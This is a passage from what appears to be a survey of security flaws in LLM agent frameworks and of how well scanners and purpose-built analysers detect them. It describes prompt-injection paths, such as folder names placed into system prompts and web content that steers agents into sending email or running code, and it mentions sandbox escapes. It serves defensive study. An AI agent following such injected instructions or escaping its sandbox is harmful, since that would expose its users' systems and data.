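A project may have many published flaws because more people have examined it. Popular projects attract more researchers, and the studies add to this bias by selecting projects with many stars. Rewards also attract researchers, and 348 of the 529 flaws that Wang and colleagues analysed came through huntr's reward scheme.

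Maintainers also influence the record by deciding what counts as a flaw. After a report that an attacker could make LlamaIndex's model delete a database table, one of its developers replied that features that turn text into SQL will always be exploitable, and that SQL flaws were generally not eligible for a reward or a CVE. That report received a CVE anyway, but others like it may not have. Shen and colleagues found ten flaws that developers discussed but did not fix, mostly cases in which model output reaches a tool. Such decisions probably make model-related flaws look rarer than they are. The novelty of prompt injection may have the opposite effect by attracting researchers.

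The number of flaws depends on how people divide them. Dong and colleagues report more than 17 variants of one SQL injection mistake in LlamaIndex's database modules, which a maintainer could publish as one flaw or separately.

### From flaws to live servers

Wang and colleagues also tried to measure how many running services have known flaws. They selected 233 flaws in 21 projects that an attacker could exploit over a network, then searched for those projects in FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems. FOFA listed 353,211 matching addresses, of which 63,243 responded. They compared each service's version with the advisories and judged 28,870 of those that responded, or 45.6%, to be vulnerable.

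Three products, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, account for 91.6% of the vulnerable services. The researchers did not attack the services to confirm that they were vulnerable, and they acknowledge that matching versions can flag safe services and miss vulnerable ones. A version number does not show whether the owner has enabled the vulnerable feature.

Version matching can make servers look safer than they are. The study counted at most 40 of the 987 responding Langflow servers as vulnerable, but its list of flaws ends in 2024, before CVE-2025-3248 was published. Servers running Langflow versions before 1.3.0 were already exposed to that flaw.

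### How well repairs work

Ma and colleagues tested whether AI agents could repair the flaws in their collection. They paired five repair agents with four language models and gave each pair a description of the flaw but not the fix. A patch counted as successful if it blocked several versions of the attack and left the software's normal functions working. The tests replayed a fixed set of harmful model outputs, so they measured whether the surrounding code was safe, not whether a model would resist the attack.

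On average, the pairings of agent and model repaired 25.8% of LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 36.6% of ecosystem flaws. The OpenHands agent with GPT-5.2-Codex did best on LLM-in-the-loop flaws, repaired 53.7% of them, and repaired 56.0% of ecosystem flaws, a gap of only 2.3 percentage points.

The researchers also checked whether other differences between the two groups explained the gap. When they adjusted for programming language, severity or year of publication separately, the odds of repairing an LLM-in-the-loop flaw were still 40% to 44% lower. Adjusting for every factor at once reduced the difference to 22%, and the paper gives no margin of error for that figure. Some of the apparent difficulty of repairing these flaws may therefore reflect which projects and flaws were in the small sample.

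Flaws that let model-written code run were easier to repair than most, perhaps because the agent can locate the repair by finding a call to `exec` or `eval`. In 15 of the 20 pairings, the agent repaired none of the flaws in displaying model output, though there were only four such flaws.

One failed repair resembles LangChain's list of forbidden names. In LlamaIndex, a model could write an SQL command that attached a new database and so created a file on the server. A patch written by an agent rejected any query containing the word "attach", which also blocked harmless queries that used the word as a name. The developers' repair made the database refuse the action, however the query was worded.

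Human developers have trouble with these flaws too. Shen and colleagues found that developers had tried to fix 159 of the 221 flaws, and that 43 of the 159 were still exploitable. In 24 of the 43, model output reached a tool, although such flaws make up less than a quarter of the collection. Fixes failed most often because filters were incomplete, and in 17 cases the developers had only added a warning or moved the code to an experimental package. A scanner's alert on a supposedly fixed version can therefore still be correct.

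### When the same mistake recurs elsewhere

Dong and colleagues tested whether a published flaw could help find similar ones in other projects, using eight known flaws and 20 code repositories. Their tool, InfraScope, uses language-model agents to describe how a known flaw works, search for similar code, and try to confirm each result by running an attack in isolation. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter the results of CodeQL queries.

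The researchers pooled everything the three tools reported and labelled it by hand. They judged 69 of the candidates to be potential vulnerabilities.

| Tool | Found, of 69 | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 34.8% | 77.4% |
| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Vulnhalla | 10 | 16 | 14.5% | 38.5% |

All eight starting flaws were of familiar types, such as command injection, SQL injection and deserialization. Vulnhalla found only 10 of the 69, even though the researchers wrote CodeQL queries for each of these types.

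A familiar flaw can escape this kind of search. In LLaMA-Factory, a tool for adapting models, a user can enter a file path in a web form, and a chain of function calls passes it to `torch.load`, which can run code hidden in a model file. A similar tool, ms-swift, has the same flaw but puts the path into a system command that starts another program, which then loads the file. An analyser that only follows function calls therefore misses the connection between the form and `torch.load` in ms-swift. Neither attack requires a language model to produce any output.

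The recall figures are rough. The 69 flaws exclude any that all three tools missed, so each tool's true recall is probably lower. Vulnhalla's language model may have discarded correct CodeQL alerts, and its competitors' developers set up the comparison. InfraScope was limited to three rounds of inspection per repository. When the researchers raised the limit for one project, it found flaws it had previously missed, at about three times the cost. InfraScope ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, an older model, and might do better with a newer one.

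InfraScope's false alarms came mainly from software that is supposed to run its users' code, such as notebooks. LangChain and its critics also disagreed over when running code is intended behavior and when it is a vulnerability.

### Do mostly traditional flaws mean that traditional tools are enough?

Shifat and colleagues conclude that existing code analysis remains relevant, and the data support this. Path traversal and injection make up 40% of the flaws that Wang and colleagues studied, and both suit taint analysis well. Even if four in five flaws are traditional, though, a conventional scanner will not necessarily find that share of them.

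A flaw's type is a poor guide to whether a scanner will find it, so the stronger conclusion doesn't follow. Another 76 of Wang and colleagues' traditional flaws, or 14.4%, are failures of access control. An analyser can't detect that a user can edit another organization's prompts without information about who owns each prompt and who should be allowed to change it. Pattern rules and taint rules don't contain this information unless somebody adds it for that application. The flaw in ms-swift is also traditional, but the obstacle to detecting it is the path the data takes.

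Scanners can find some model-specific flaws. Wang and colleagues class unsafe loading of model files as specific to language models, and a simple rule can find many of the calls that do it. Nearly half of Ma and colleagues' LLM-in-the-loop flaws involve running generated code or expressions, often through `exec` or `eval`. A simple rule can flag those calls too, as in LLMMathChain.

Even a scanner that found every flaw except those that depend on model output would miss 4.5% of Wang and colleagues' collection and 28.1% of Shen and colleagues', so the result would be much worse for a team that runs agents. The missed flaws might also be more serious than average. Ma and colleagues report that 51.2% of LLM-in-the-loop flaws are rated critical, but they give the difference from ecosystem flaws as 15.5 percentage points in one place and 28.8 in another.

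Only a test on known flaws can show what scanners find. Zhang and colleagues report that their analyser for agent code found 40 of the 42 flaws in their own small benchmark, with substantially better recall than common scanners.

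## How many known flaws conventional scanners find

The largest test of conventional scanners on agent code uses OpenClaw, which had 602 published advisories between January 31 and May 15, 2026. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, turned 446 of them into a benchmark called OpenClawBench and ran Semgrep and CodeQL on the vulnerable code. They then added their own rules for agent software, called ClawAudit, and ran both scanners again. (Agent Audit comes from a different team, though its first author is also named Zhang.)

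### 446 advisories from one project

For each advisory, the researchers found the code change that fixed the flaw and downloaded the pre-fix versions of the files it touched. They dropped 130 advisories because they could not find the fix and another 26 because there was no JavaScript or TypeScript to scan. According to the paper's appendix, only 365 advisories had a link to a fix, but the benchmark contains 446, so the exact selection is unclear.

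They wrote their rules from the 229 advisories published before April 1, 2026, and tested the rules on the 217 published later. They collected the later advisories only after finishing the rules, and ran the test once. These precautions matter because a rule written to match a particular flaw will find it.

Semgrep ran in its paid Pro edition with about 2,815 rules. CodeQL ran its extended security suite for JavaScript, which has 104 queries.

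| Scanner | Found, of 229 used for writing rules | Found, of 217 held out |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Pro | 58 (25.3%) | 47 (21.7%) |
| CodeQL, extended suite | 28 (12.2%) | 30 (13.8%) |
| Both together | 74 (32.3%) | 68 (31.3%) |
| Semgrep Pro with ClawAudit | 150 (65.5%) | 145 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit | 181 (79.0%) | 163 (75.1%) |

The two standard scanners found mostly different flaws, with only nine of the 217 held-out advisories in common, and together they missed 149. Semgrep Pro found four of the 12 critical flaws in the whole benchmark, and CodeQL found two. With ClawAudit's rules, each scanner found ten.

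### Ordinary flaws in unfamiliar code

Most of the missed flaws are of old types. The most common in the benchmark is authorization bypass, in which a program lets someone do what they have no right to do, followed by path traversal and command injection. Recall for selected types, over all 446 advisories, was:

| Type of flaw | Advisories | Semgrep Pro | Semgrep with ClawAudit | CodeQL | CodeQL with ClawAudit |
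|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symlink following | 15 | 0% | 86.7% | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Race between check and use | 10 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Path traversal | 31 | 16.1% | 83.9% | 16.1% | 80.6% |
| Command injection | 30 | 43.3% | 73.3% | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| Server-side request forgery | 20 | 25.0% | 75.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% |
| Authorization bypass | 77 | 23.4% | 58.4% | 9.1% | 80.5% |
| Information exposure | 10 | 0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% |
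| Incomplete denylist | 16 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% |

The first and last rows differ most. A symbolic link, or symlink, is a file that points to another location. An agent confined to one folder may check that a path lies inside the folder, then follow a link there to a file outside it. This mistake has a recognisable form, because the code opens a path without first finding out where it leads. Semgrep Pro found none of the 15 cases, while ClawAudit's rules found 13 with either scanner. An incomplete denylist, which is a list of forbidden things with an entry missing, has no such form because it looks like any other list.

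Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the standard rules' low recall to a mismatch between the rules and OpenClaw's code. The rules describe what web applications usually do, and they work well on typical web flaws such as cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in someone else's browser. OpenClaw does other things, often through its own helper functions. One advisory, for example, concerns a kind of code that few web applications have. OpenClaw copied the name of the user's working folder into the system prompt, so a folder name could contain instructions to the model.

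The mismatch is probably only part of the explanation, since scanners can also do badly on conventional software. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports a scan of four plugins for WordPress, a common system for running websites. The free edition of Semgrep, using three public rule sets, found none of the plugins' known flaws but raised 19 other alerts. Four plugins are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the result shows that 21.7% is not unusually low.

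### What the added rules look for

ClawAudit consists of 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries. Many of them look for a risky operation in a function that contains no matching safety check. The CodeQL query for path traversal, in simplified form, does this:

```python
1  for call in calls_to("path.join"):
2      risky = any_name_contains(call.arguments, ["input", "user", "filename"])
3      guarded = function_around(call).calls_any(["startsWith", "realpath"])
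4      if risky and not guarded:
5          report(call)
```

`path.join` combines parts of a file path. The real query has longer lists of names in lines 2 and 3 but works the same way. The query doesn't track data. Line 2 uses only a variable's name to determine whether an attacker might control it, so it can flag a fixed value stored in `filename` and will miss an attacker's path stored in `location`. Line 3 accepts any call with a listed name, even if the call checks something unrelated.

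One of the checks this query accepts, `startsWith`, is doubtful because it compares only the beginning of a string. That is how LangChain's web crawler came to accept addresses on other people's sites. ClawAudit also has a Semgrep rule called `path-boundary-startswith-only`, which, judging by its name, reports this same check.

The paper attributes CodeQL's larger gain to the fact that it can find a safety check anywhere in the surrounding function, while Semgrep examines only the code immediately around the operation. That doesn't quite explain the result, because a scanner that recognizes more checks should raise fewer alerts, which would improve precision but not recall. Perhaps the researchers could write broader queries in CodeQL because they could better exclude safe code.

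### What counted as a hit

OpenClawBench gave a scanner credit for an advisory if it raised any alert in any file that the fix changed. The researchers chose this loose scoring rule because a fix often moves code around or adds a check some distance from the original mistake, so matching exact lines would have missed correct alerts. But the alert didn't have to concern the flaw, so a detection rule that fires often, including a standard one, will gain recall simply by firing in the right files. Under this scoring rule, an unrelated alert in the WordPress test would have counted as a success if it was in the right file.

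The denylist results give a rough idea of how often scanners got credit for unrelated alerts. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues, code with an incomplete denylist is indistinguishable from correct code without an outside specification of what the list should contain. Yet with ClawAudit, Semgrep got credit for 6 of the 16 denylist flaws and CodeQL for 8. If the missing entry left nothing for a rule to match, most of those alerts were presumably about something else in the same files. Sixteen flaws are a small sample, and some of the fixes may also have repaired a mistake that a rule could match. Still, coincidence could account for a good part of the overall rates of 66.8% and 75.1%, though it is a less likely explanation for finding 13 of 15 symlink flaws.

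The same doubt applies to authorization bypass. CodeQL with ClawAudit reached 80.5% on these flaws, but only four of the 30 added queries deal with authentication or authorization, so queries about other things probably produced some of the hits.

Splitting the advisories by date is also a weaker safeguard than splitting them by project would be. All 446 advisories come from one fast-changing codebase, and fixes made in March and April may well have touched the same files. If a rule written for an earlier flaw still flags the same file, it is also counted as detecting the later one. Recall on the two sets was within four percentage points for every configuration, but this overlap makes that similarity weaker evidence that the rules would work elsewhere. The researchers expect many of the rules to transfer to other local agents but have not tested this.

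CodeQL with ClawAudit found 90% of the 20 command-injection flaws that the researchers had used to write rules, but only 60% of the 10 they had held out for testing. They traced the drop to two queries that described the dangerous call too narrowly.

Running the same rules on the repaired files would help separate detection from coincidence, because an alert that remains after the fix was probably not about the flaw. OpenClawBench contains only vulnerable code, so it lacks this comparison. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes it for six OpenClaw flaws. The paper's own tool flagged all six vulnerable versions and none of the repaired ones. Six flaws is a small sample, but an alert in this test is stronger evidence of detection than an alert on vulnerable code alone.

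### Fifty alerts on the current code

To estimate how many false alarms the scanners raise, Zhang, Li and colleagues also scanned the complete OpenClaw code as of June 5, 2026, which had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files. Outside test code, Semgrep with ClawAudit raised 3,473 alerts and CodeQL with ClawAudit raised 3,756. One reviewer examined 25 alerts from each scanner and judged three from each to be correct, a precision of 12%. An alert counted as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule describes, even if the reviewer had not shown that anyone could exploit it.

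The 12% precision found in the sample can't be used to estimate how many of the 3,473 alerts are real problems, because the researchers spread the sample over the different rules instead of drawing alerts at random. A rule that fired a few times could therefore count for as much as one that fired hundreds of times. Suppose one rule fires 1,000 times and is always wrong, and another fires ten times and is always right. Taking one alert from each gives a precision of 50%, but the precision of the whole list is about 1%.

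The six correct alerts came from six different narrow rules, including one for sandboxes that are off by default and another for login functions that let people in by default. The rules that fired most often, such as those for joining paths and writing files, produced no correct alerts in the sample. Precision over the whole list is therefore probably below 12%, though 50 alerts checked by a single reviewer are not enough to establish the figure.

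The standard CodeQL queries that finished on the same code raised 216 alerts. With ClawAudit, the number of alerts rose about 17-fold and the number of held-out advisories credited to CodeQL rose about 5.4-fold. The comparison is rough because some of the standard queries never finished. A developer who wants a usable list today would do better to keep the narrow rules and leave the rest for a special audit, which is close to what the researchers recommend.

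### The queries that did not finish

On the full code, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard queries produced no result within a limit of four hours per query, on a machine with 64 processor cores and 256 GB of memory. They included the queries for command injection and server-side request forgery, two of the most common types of flaw in the benchmark. These queries trace data through the program, and the paper suggests that an agent has more and longer paths to trace than the web servers the queries were written for. It also cautions that the result applies to this setup and time limit. ClawAudit's own queries finished in seconds or minutes, largely because many of them don't trace data across the program.

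All the standard queries finished on the small samples used to measure recall. But each sample contained only the files that the fix had changed, on average less than 30 kB of code, so neither CodeQL nor Semgrep Pro could trace attacker-controlled data to its source if it entered through another file.

The 13.8% recall was therefore measured with most of the program missing. CodeQL might have found more flaws in the complete program if its taint queries had finished, but no figure in the study shows how many more. Vulnhalla's low recall in Dong and colleagues' comparison suggests the gain might have been modest, but Vulnhalla also filters CodeQL's alerts, which may have lowered its recall.

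### Flaws with no recognisable code shape

A recent flaw in a Git client for developers who use coding assistants shows why scanners struggle with denylists. Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, can run other programs during ordinary operations, and the settings that name those programs can be stored in a project's folder. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) explains that the client disabled several of these settings every time it called Git but left one active, which controls filters that transform a file before Git compares versions. If a developer viewed the changes to a file in a hostile folder, Git could run the attacker's program. The client's developers have since fixed the flaw, and GitLab found similar flaws in other widely used coding agents.

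A scanner examining this code would find a call to Git with several protective options, which looks like careful programming. To detect the gap, it would need a complete list of the ways Git can start a program. Even that might not be enough, because a project can give such a filter any name and assign it to individual files, so there is no single fixed setting to add to the list. A comment in the client's code mentioned the missing protection. Pattern and taint rules normally ignore comments, but a person or language model reading the file could have noticed this one.

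Missing authorization differs because the information needed to detect it is often in the program but outside the flawed function. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), GitHub researcher Peter Stöckli says these flaws often appear as inconsistencies, where one endpoint lacks an access check that similar endpoints have. An analyser can look for these inconsistencies if it groups similar endpoints, such as Langflow's public endpoints, but not if it examines each function separately. Zhang, Li and colleagues similarly propose that an analyser infer the access policy from the checks a program makes elsewhere.

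Stöckli's team uses language models for this comparison because he considers them especially good at finding inconsistencies. The models first record what each part of a program is for, so that a function meant to run commands doesn't count as a flaw just because it runs them. Standard scanners have no record of that purpose, so they also can't be used to settle the argument over LangChain's code-running chains.

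Whether a model that reads code finds more flaws depends heavily on how people use it. In the WordPress test, a language-model method found three of the four known flaws that Semgrep missed. In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find 20 known flaws in one version of OpenClaw without supporting tools. It found none in one attempt and two in each of the other two. Newer models may do better, but in that test, pointing a model at a large codebase was no substitute for a scanner. According to Help Net Security, GitHub's standard commercial AI scan selects files and functions to examine within a time limit, and a more thorough scan was still in private preview in December 2026.

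### Agent Audit and its benchmark

Zhang, Nian and Zhao's Agent Audit examines an agent's settings as well as its code. It runs four scanners in parallel. One traces data through Python code, one looks for passwords and keys, one reads MCP configuration files, and one looks for excessive privileges such as administrator access without a password.

The code scanner treats certain model results as untrusted, including the value returned by LangChain's `chain.invoke()`. Declaring the reply a source in this way is the repair for the six-line program. However, the scanner follows data only within a single function, so it cannot track a reply that one function receives and another executes.

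Agent Audit also gives each finding a confidence score. A dangerous operation inside a function that the model can call as a tool starts at 0.90, and one in an ordinary function starts at 0.55. If the scanner recognizes a sanitizer, it multiplies the score by 0.20. Findings that score at least 0.92 should block a release, those from 0.60 up to 0.92 are warnings, and those from 0.30 up to 0.60 are informational. The scanner hides anything lower.

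As described, the sanitizer rule could hide real flaws. Its list of sanitizers includes Python's `isinstance()`, which checks only what type of value a variable holds. If a tool confirms that the model's reply is text and then passes it to `eval`, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.18 and the finding disappears, although the check does nothing to stop malicious code. Agent Audit has more than 20 other adjustments, and some of them may prevent this.

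The team tested the tool on Agent-Vuln-Bench, a benchmark it also built. The benchmark has 22 samples with 42 flaws: 19 involving injection and code execution, 9 involving MCP and other components, and 14 involving data and authentication. Some samples reproduce published flaws, including the one in LLMMathChain, and others imitate mistakes the team had seen in real agents. To count, a finding had to match both the file and the line number, a much stricter rule than OpenClawBench's.

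| Scanner | Flaws found | Flaws missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 2 | 6 | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Semgrep | 10 | 32 | 0 | 23.8% | 100% |
| Bandit | 11 | 26 | 0 | 29.7% | 100% |

Bandit's row accounts for only 37 of the 42 flaws. If the other five also count as missed, its recall is 26.2%, and it found only one more flaw than Semgrep.

Much of Agent Audit's lead comes from the choice of flaws. Of the 42 flaws, 10 are in MCP configurations, of which Semgrep found none, and 12 are exposed credentials, of which it found one. Without those two groups, Semgrep found 9 of the remaining 20 flaws, or 45%, and Agent Audit found 19. The difference is still large, but Semgrep's result fits the finding that conventional scanners can recognize an unsafe `eval` in agent code. Its low score on configuration files is weak evidence of how well it analyses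 code, because its standard rules don't interpret those files. Configuration files are still a source of risk, and a company that scans only its Python code will miss the flaws in them.

The same people chose the flaws, annotated them and wrote the rules, and the paper describes no held-out set like the one for ClawAudit. The 95% recall therefore mainly confirms that the rules work as intended on examples their makers had in mind. The team had listed a rule for the type of flaw behind one of the two misses but had not yet implemented it. The six false alarms, all from the MCP rules, are also a poor indication of how many a user would see in a large project.

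### Agent Audit on two real projects

Lv and colleagues ran Agent Audit on Langflow and on Aider, a command-line assistant that edits code, and checked the reported flaws by hand. They confirmed none in Langflow and three in Aider. AgentFuzz, which tests agents by running them, found three in Langflow and none in Aider.

Many of Agent Audit's alerts were false. For example, it reported dummy keys in test files as exposed credentials, although its secret scanner is supposed to lower the score of anything in a test file. The zero for Langflow is plausible because the tool can't trace a path beyond a single function, and the path to `exec` in Langflow's public endpoint ran through several files.

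The rerun is also biased, because Lv and colleagues were comparing Agent Audit with their own tool, which did better on both projects. Agent-Vuln-Bench also gives credit for pointing to a dangerous line, while the rerun counted only flaws that an attacker could reach in the working program, so a useful alert about a badly chosen permission could be excluded. Even so, Agent Audit found 40 of 42 flaws in the benchmark but only three confirmed flaws in two large projects, which suggests that the benchmark result is weak evidence of how well it performs on complete applications.

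### Do the standard rules now cover model output?

The OpenClaw test used a CodeQL version from December 2025, before GitHub added its query for detecting user text in system prompts. According to GitHub's *System prompt injection*, the query is in the default suite for JavaScript and TypeScript and also detects user text inserted into the descriptions of an agent's tools. GitHub rates the query's precision as high but gives no measurements on that page.

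The query would probably have changed the OpenClaw results only slightly. It might not catch the folder name in the system prompt, because CodeQL's default settings treat only data from the network as untrusted. It also accepts code as safe if the user's text is checked against a fixed list of permitted values or moved from the system prompt into an ordinary user message. A fixed list does limit what an attacker can enter. Moving the text makes it harder to override the developer's instructions, but it doesn't protect a program that executes the model's reply. The attack on LLMMathChain arrived as an ordinary question, so a JavaScript version of that chain with the question in a user message would pass the query and still run the attacker's code.

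Scanners still rarely track a model's reply. Xu and colleagues report that CodeQL and Semgrep never mark a model's output as a taint source. By default, Semgrep can carry taint through the model call, but only if the prompt was already tainted.

Some commercial scanners also track what a program does with a model's output. Snyk, a security company, shows its analyser reporting command injection in a Python program that passes text from a model's response to a system command. In a second example, a web page displays a model's reply unsafely. Both are short programs that Snyk chose for its own product page, and the company gives no recall or precision figures for real agents.

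## Static analysis built for agent code

Conventional scanners often cannot trace an agent program past a model call, or past a point where the framework chooses which function to call at run time. Since 2024, researchers have built analysers that represent one or both of these steps. LLMSmith searches frameworks for routes to code execution. TaintP2X follows model output to dangerous operations. AgentFlow and AgentSecGraph build graphs of agents and the tools they can use, and IAL-Scan looks for agents that can run forever. These five tools analyse framework behavior in more depth than ClawAudit, many of whose rules look for particular names or missing checks, and Agent Audit, which follows data only within one function.

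### LLMSmith: searching backwards from `exec`

Liu and colleagues built LLMSmith to find functions that fit their definition of a vulnerable framework function, one that ends by running code from the user's input or the model's reply. The search starts at the end of that path. In simplified form:

```python
1  def trace(function, chain):
2      if function in public_functions:
3          return report(chain)
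4      files = files_that_mention(function.name)
5      graph = call_graph(files)
6      for caller in graph.callers(function):
7          trace(caller, [caller] + chain)
```

A call graph records which functions can call which others, and building one for an entire framework is slow. LLMSmith avoids most of that work by using a plain text search to find the files that mention the function it is tracing, then building a graph only for those files. It finds the function's callers in the graph and repeats the search for each caller until it reaches a function that application developers use directly.

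This can fail in LangChain's Pandas DataFrame agent, which Consumer Reports used. The agent's `exec` call is in the `_run` method of the `PythonAstREPLTool` class. A developer calls `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, which returns a general-purpose `AgentExecutor` object that runs whatever tools it holds, so no direct call connects it to this particular `_run` method. LLMSmith therefore has a rule for methods that a framework calls indirectly. It looks up the parent and child classes, finds where the program creates objects of those classes, and continues the search from there. The rule resolved six of the eight indirect calls of this kind in the frameworks.

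The researchers compared LLMSmith with PyCG, an existing tool for building Python call graphs, which LLMSmith itself uses on individual files. When run on 11 whole frameworks, PyCG found 13 chains of calls, while LLMSmith found 51 in the same frameworks. PyCG exceeded the one-hour limit on four of them, including LangChain, which had more than 1,600 Python files. LLMSmith found 24 of its 38 additional chains in those four. On the seven frameworks that PyCG finished, it found 13 chains and LLMSmith found 27. Most of LLMSmith's advantage therefore came from frameworks where PyCG ran out of time, and its rule for hidden calls probably explains only some of the rest. The paper gives LLMSmith's total time as about 20 seconds, but the times it lists for the individual frameworks add up to 44 seconds.

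LLMSmith is fast because it follows function calls without tracking data. It checks whether a public function can lead to one that runs code, but not whether the user's input or the model's reply determines that code, which is the central condition in the definition. On the six-line program, it would report a path to `exec` even if line 5 set `code` to a constant. The model call in line 4 can't stop the search, because LLMSmith doesn't need to trace values through it.

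The researchers supplied the missing step by hand, reading all 51 chains and trying to exploit them. They got 44 to run arbitrary code and counted the other seven as false positives, a rate of 13.7%. Only one of the seven (2.0% of all chains) came from a mistake in extracting the chain. In others, an attacker could not control the argument, or the framework confined the code. Auto-GPT, for example, ran the code in a Docker container, so the researchers recorded no vulnerability. But other researchers had already escaped that container by overwriting its configuration file (CVE-2023-37273). A reviewer who dismisses a chain because of a sandbox is therefore assuming that the sandbox is secure.

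The 51 chains led to 20 vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed 17, and to 13 CVEs. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 through a prompt. Two others required the application to load a hostile file, and one required only a web request to Langflow's endpoint for validating component code. Liu and colleagues list the Langflow flaw as CVE-2023-40977. It is in the same endpoint as CVE-2025-3248, which attackers were exploiting within weeks of its publication in April 2025. The paper appeared in October 2024, so a search for routes to `exec` had found the flaw it lists at least six months before those attacks.

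To see whether framework flaws affect finished products, the team also tested 51 applications, a number that matches the count of chains only by coincidence. Attacks succeeded on 17, of which 16 allowed remote code execution and one allowed SQL injection. The result depended heavily on whether the source code was public:

| Applications | Tested | Exploited | Broken or not working | Other failures |
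|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public source code | 24 | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| No public source code | 27 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

Of the 17 working applications with public code, 14 were exploitable. The researchers had found these applications by searching GitHub for calls to six functions they already knew to be vulnerable, so this rate is not an estimate for applications in general. It does show that a chain found in a framework is a good predictor of vulnerabilities in programs that use it. Nine of the closed-source applications apparently could not run code at all, and two more ran it in the visitor's browser, where it could not harm the server.

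LLMSmith finds only call chains that end in a function on its starting list, which includes `exec`, `eval` and `subprocess.run`. After LLMMathChain switched from `exec` to numexpr, LLMSmith would have missed it unless someone had added numexpr's `evaluate` to the list.

### TaintP2X: treating the reply as untrusted

Unlike LLMSmith, TaintP2X, by He and colleagues, tracks values through the program. It starts from the model's reply, which it treats as untrusted. If the program overwrites the reply with a constant before calling `exec`, the path ends and TaintP2X does not report it.

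Its filter for hard-coded prompts removes some false alarms, but a small change to a program can make a removed alert necessary. Suppose a program always sends a model the same request for a script to tidy a folder, then runs the reply. The filter removes the alert because the prompt is fixed. If the developer then adds the folder's file names to the prompt, the alert should return, because anyone who can name a file in the folder can now give the model instructions.

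The filter can also remove a correct alert, as when a provider's model searches the web in response to a fixed prompt.

Frameworks make it harder to determine what a prompt contains. A developer may write a few fixed sentences of instructions, and the framework then adds the conversation, stored memories and the results of earlier tool calls. In *AGENTFLOW*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe TaintP2X as a tool for applications that embed model calls in conventional code, and say it doesn't directly analyse programs whose structure a framework defines. Four of the five researchers also worked on TaintP2X, so they are describing a limit of their own tool.

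### What a call graph leaves out

AgentFlow is for programs written with an agent framework. This example, in the style of OpenAI's agent framework, is simplified from one in the paper. One agent searches the web and can hand a task to another, which can send email.

```python
1  memory = Session("research.db")
2  @tool
3  def search_web(query): ...
4  send_email = RemoteTool("mail-server", approval="always")
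5  ops = Agent(instructions=OPS_TEXT, tools=[send_email])
6  research = Agent(instructions=RESEARCH_TEXT, tools=[search_web], handoffs=[ops])
7  run(research, request, session=memory)
```

An ordinary call graph of this file shows that the program calls `Session`, `RemoteTool`, `Agent` and `run`. Nothing in the graph calls `search_web`, so it looks unused. The graph shows no call from `research` to `ops`, because both are objects that the program passes around. `send_email` is a description of a tool on another server, so there is no function body to examine. Adding the framework's source code would be of limited help, because `run` probably looks up tools by name in a table. An analyser would then have to leave that call unresolved or assume that any agent can use any tool.

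AgentFlow first recognizes framework constructs such as `@tool`, `Agent` and `handoffs`. It then connects each name to its definition, linking `send_email` in line 5 to the remote tool in line 4. Finally, it builds a graph of what the framework will do with these objects. The graph has six kinds of nodes: agents, prompts, models, tools and other capabilities, memory, and control policies such as the approval rule.

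| Code | What AgentFlow adds | What an ordinary call graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| Line 4, `approval` | a control policy in front of `send_email` | an argument to `RemoteTool` |
| Line 5, `tools` | `ops` can call `send_email` and choose its arguments | a call to `Agent` |
| Line 6, `tools` | `research` can call `search_web`, and the results return to `research` | a call to `Agent` |
| Line 6, `handoffs` | `research` can pass control and a message to `ops` | a call to `Agent` |
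| Line 7, `session` | `research` can read and write the stored memory | a call to `run` |

These links give the graph a path that is missing from the call graph. Content from a stranger's web page can enter through `search_web`, influence `research`, travel in the message to `ops`, and affect an email. AgentFlow deliberately includes every step that the program's structure permits, but a given run may not follow this path, because the model decides at run time whether to hand over the task and whether to send anything.

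The graph keeps three sets of links over the same nodes. One records which components belong together, one which component can pass control to which, and one where data can go. To look for risks, AgentFlow searches for a prompt p, an agent a and a sensitive tool c that satisfy three conditions:

p ⇝ a through data links, a ⇝ c through control links, and (a, c) ∈ E_arg

Here ⇝ means a path of one or more links, and E_arg is the set of pairs in which the agent supplies the tool's arguments. In the example, p can be the prompt of `research`, a is `ops`, and c is `send_email`. As defined, the search reports this combination even with the approval rule in place, because the rule is only another node on the control path. A reviewer can see the rule in the graph and decide whether the person approving each email is likely to notice a bad one.

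### What AgentFlow found

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub that use any of five frameworks. It reported 4,357 separate findings in 238 of the projects (4.4%). The most common possible effect was sending something out (129 projects), followed by file access (74), database queries (42), and running commands or code (41). Half the analyses took 14 seconds or less.

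Two of the researchers read the code behind 100 sampled AgentFlow reports and upheld 73. In 25 of the 27 they rejected, the path was real but the tool at the end seemed harmless: 13 only read files, seven made read-only database queries, and five were restricted calculators. Some of these judgments are debatable, because EchoLeak did its damage by reading private data and attackers escaped the restricted calculator in LoLLMs. If a few of the 25 are exploitable, AgentFlow's precision is higher than 73%, but someone would have to examine the tools to find out.

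The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. The causes included commands inside custom helper functions, tools that the program attached while running, and LangGraph's way of connecting tools to stored state. Recall can't be calculated from this sample without knowing the total number of such agents. If there were 10,000, the same rate would mean about 900 missed risks.

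The LangGraph cases may be part of a larger pattern. AgentFlow depends on descriptions of framework constructs that its developers wrote by hand, and the share of projects it flagged varies with the framework:

| Framework | Constructs described | Of these, constructs that move data | Projects | Projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 48 | 12 | 442 | 63 (14.3%) |
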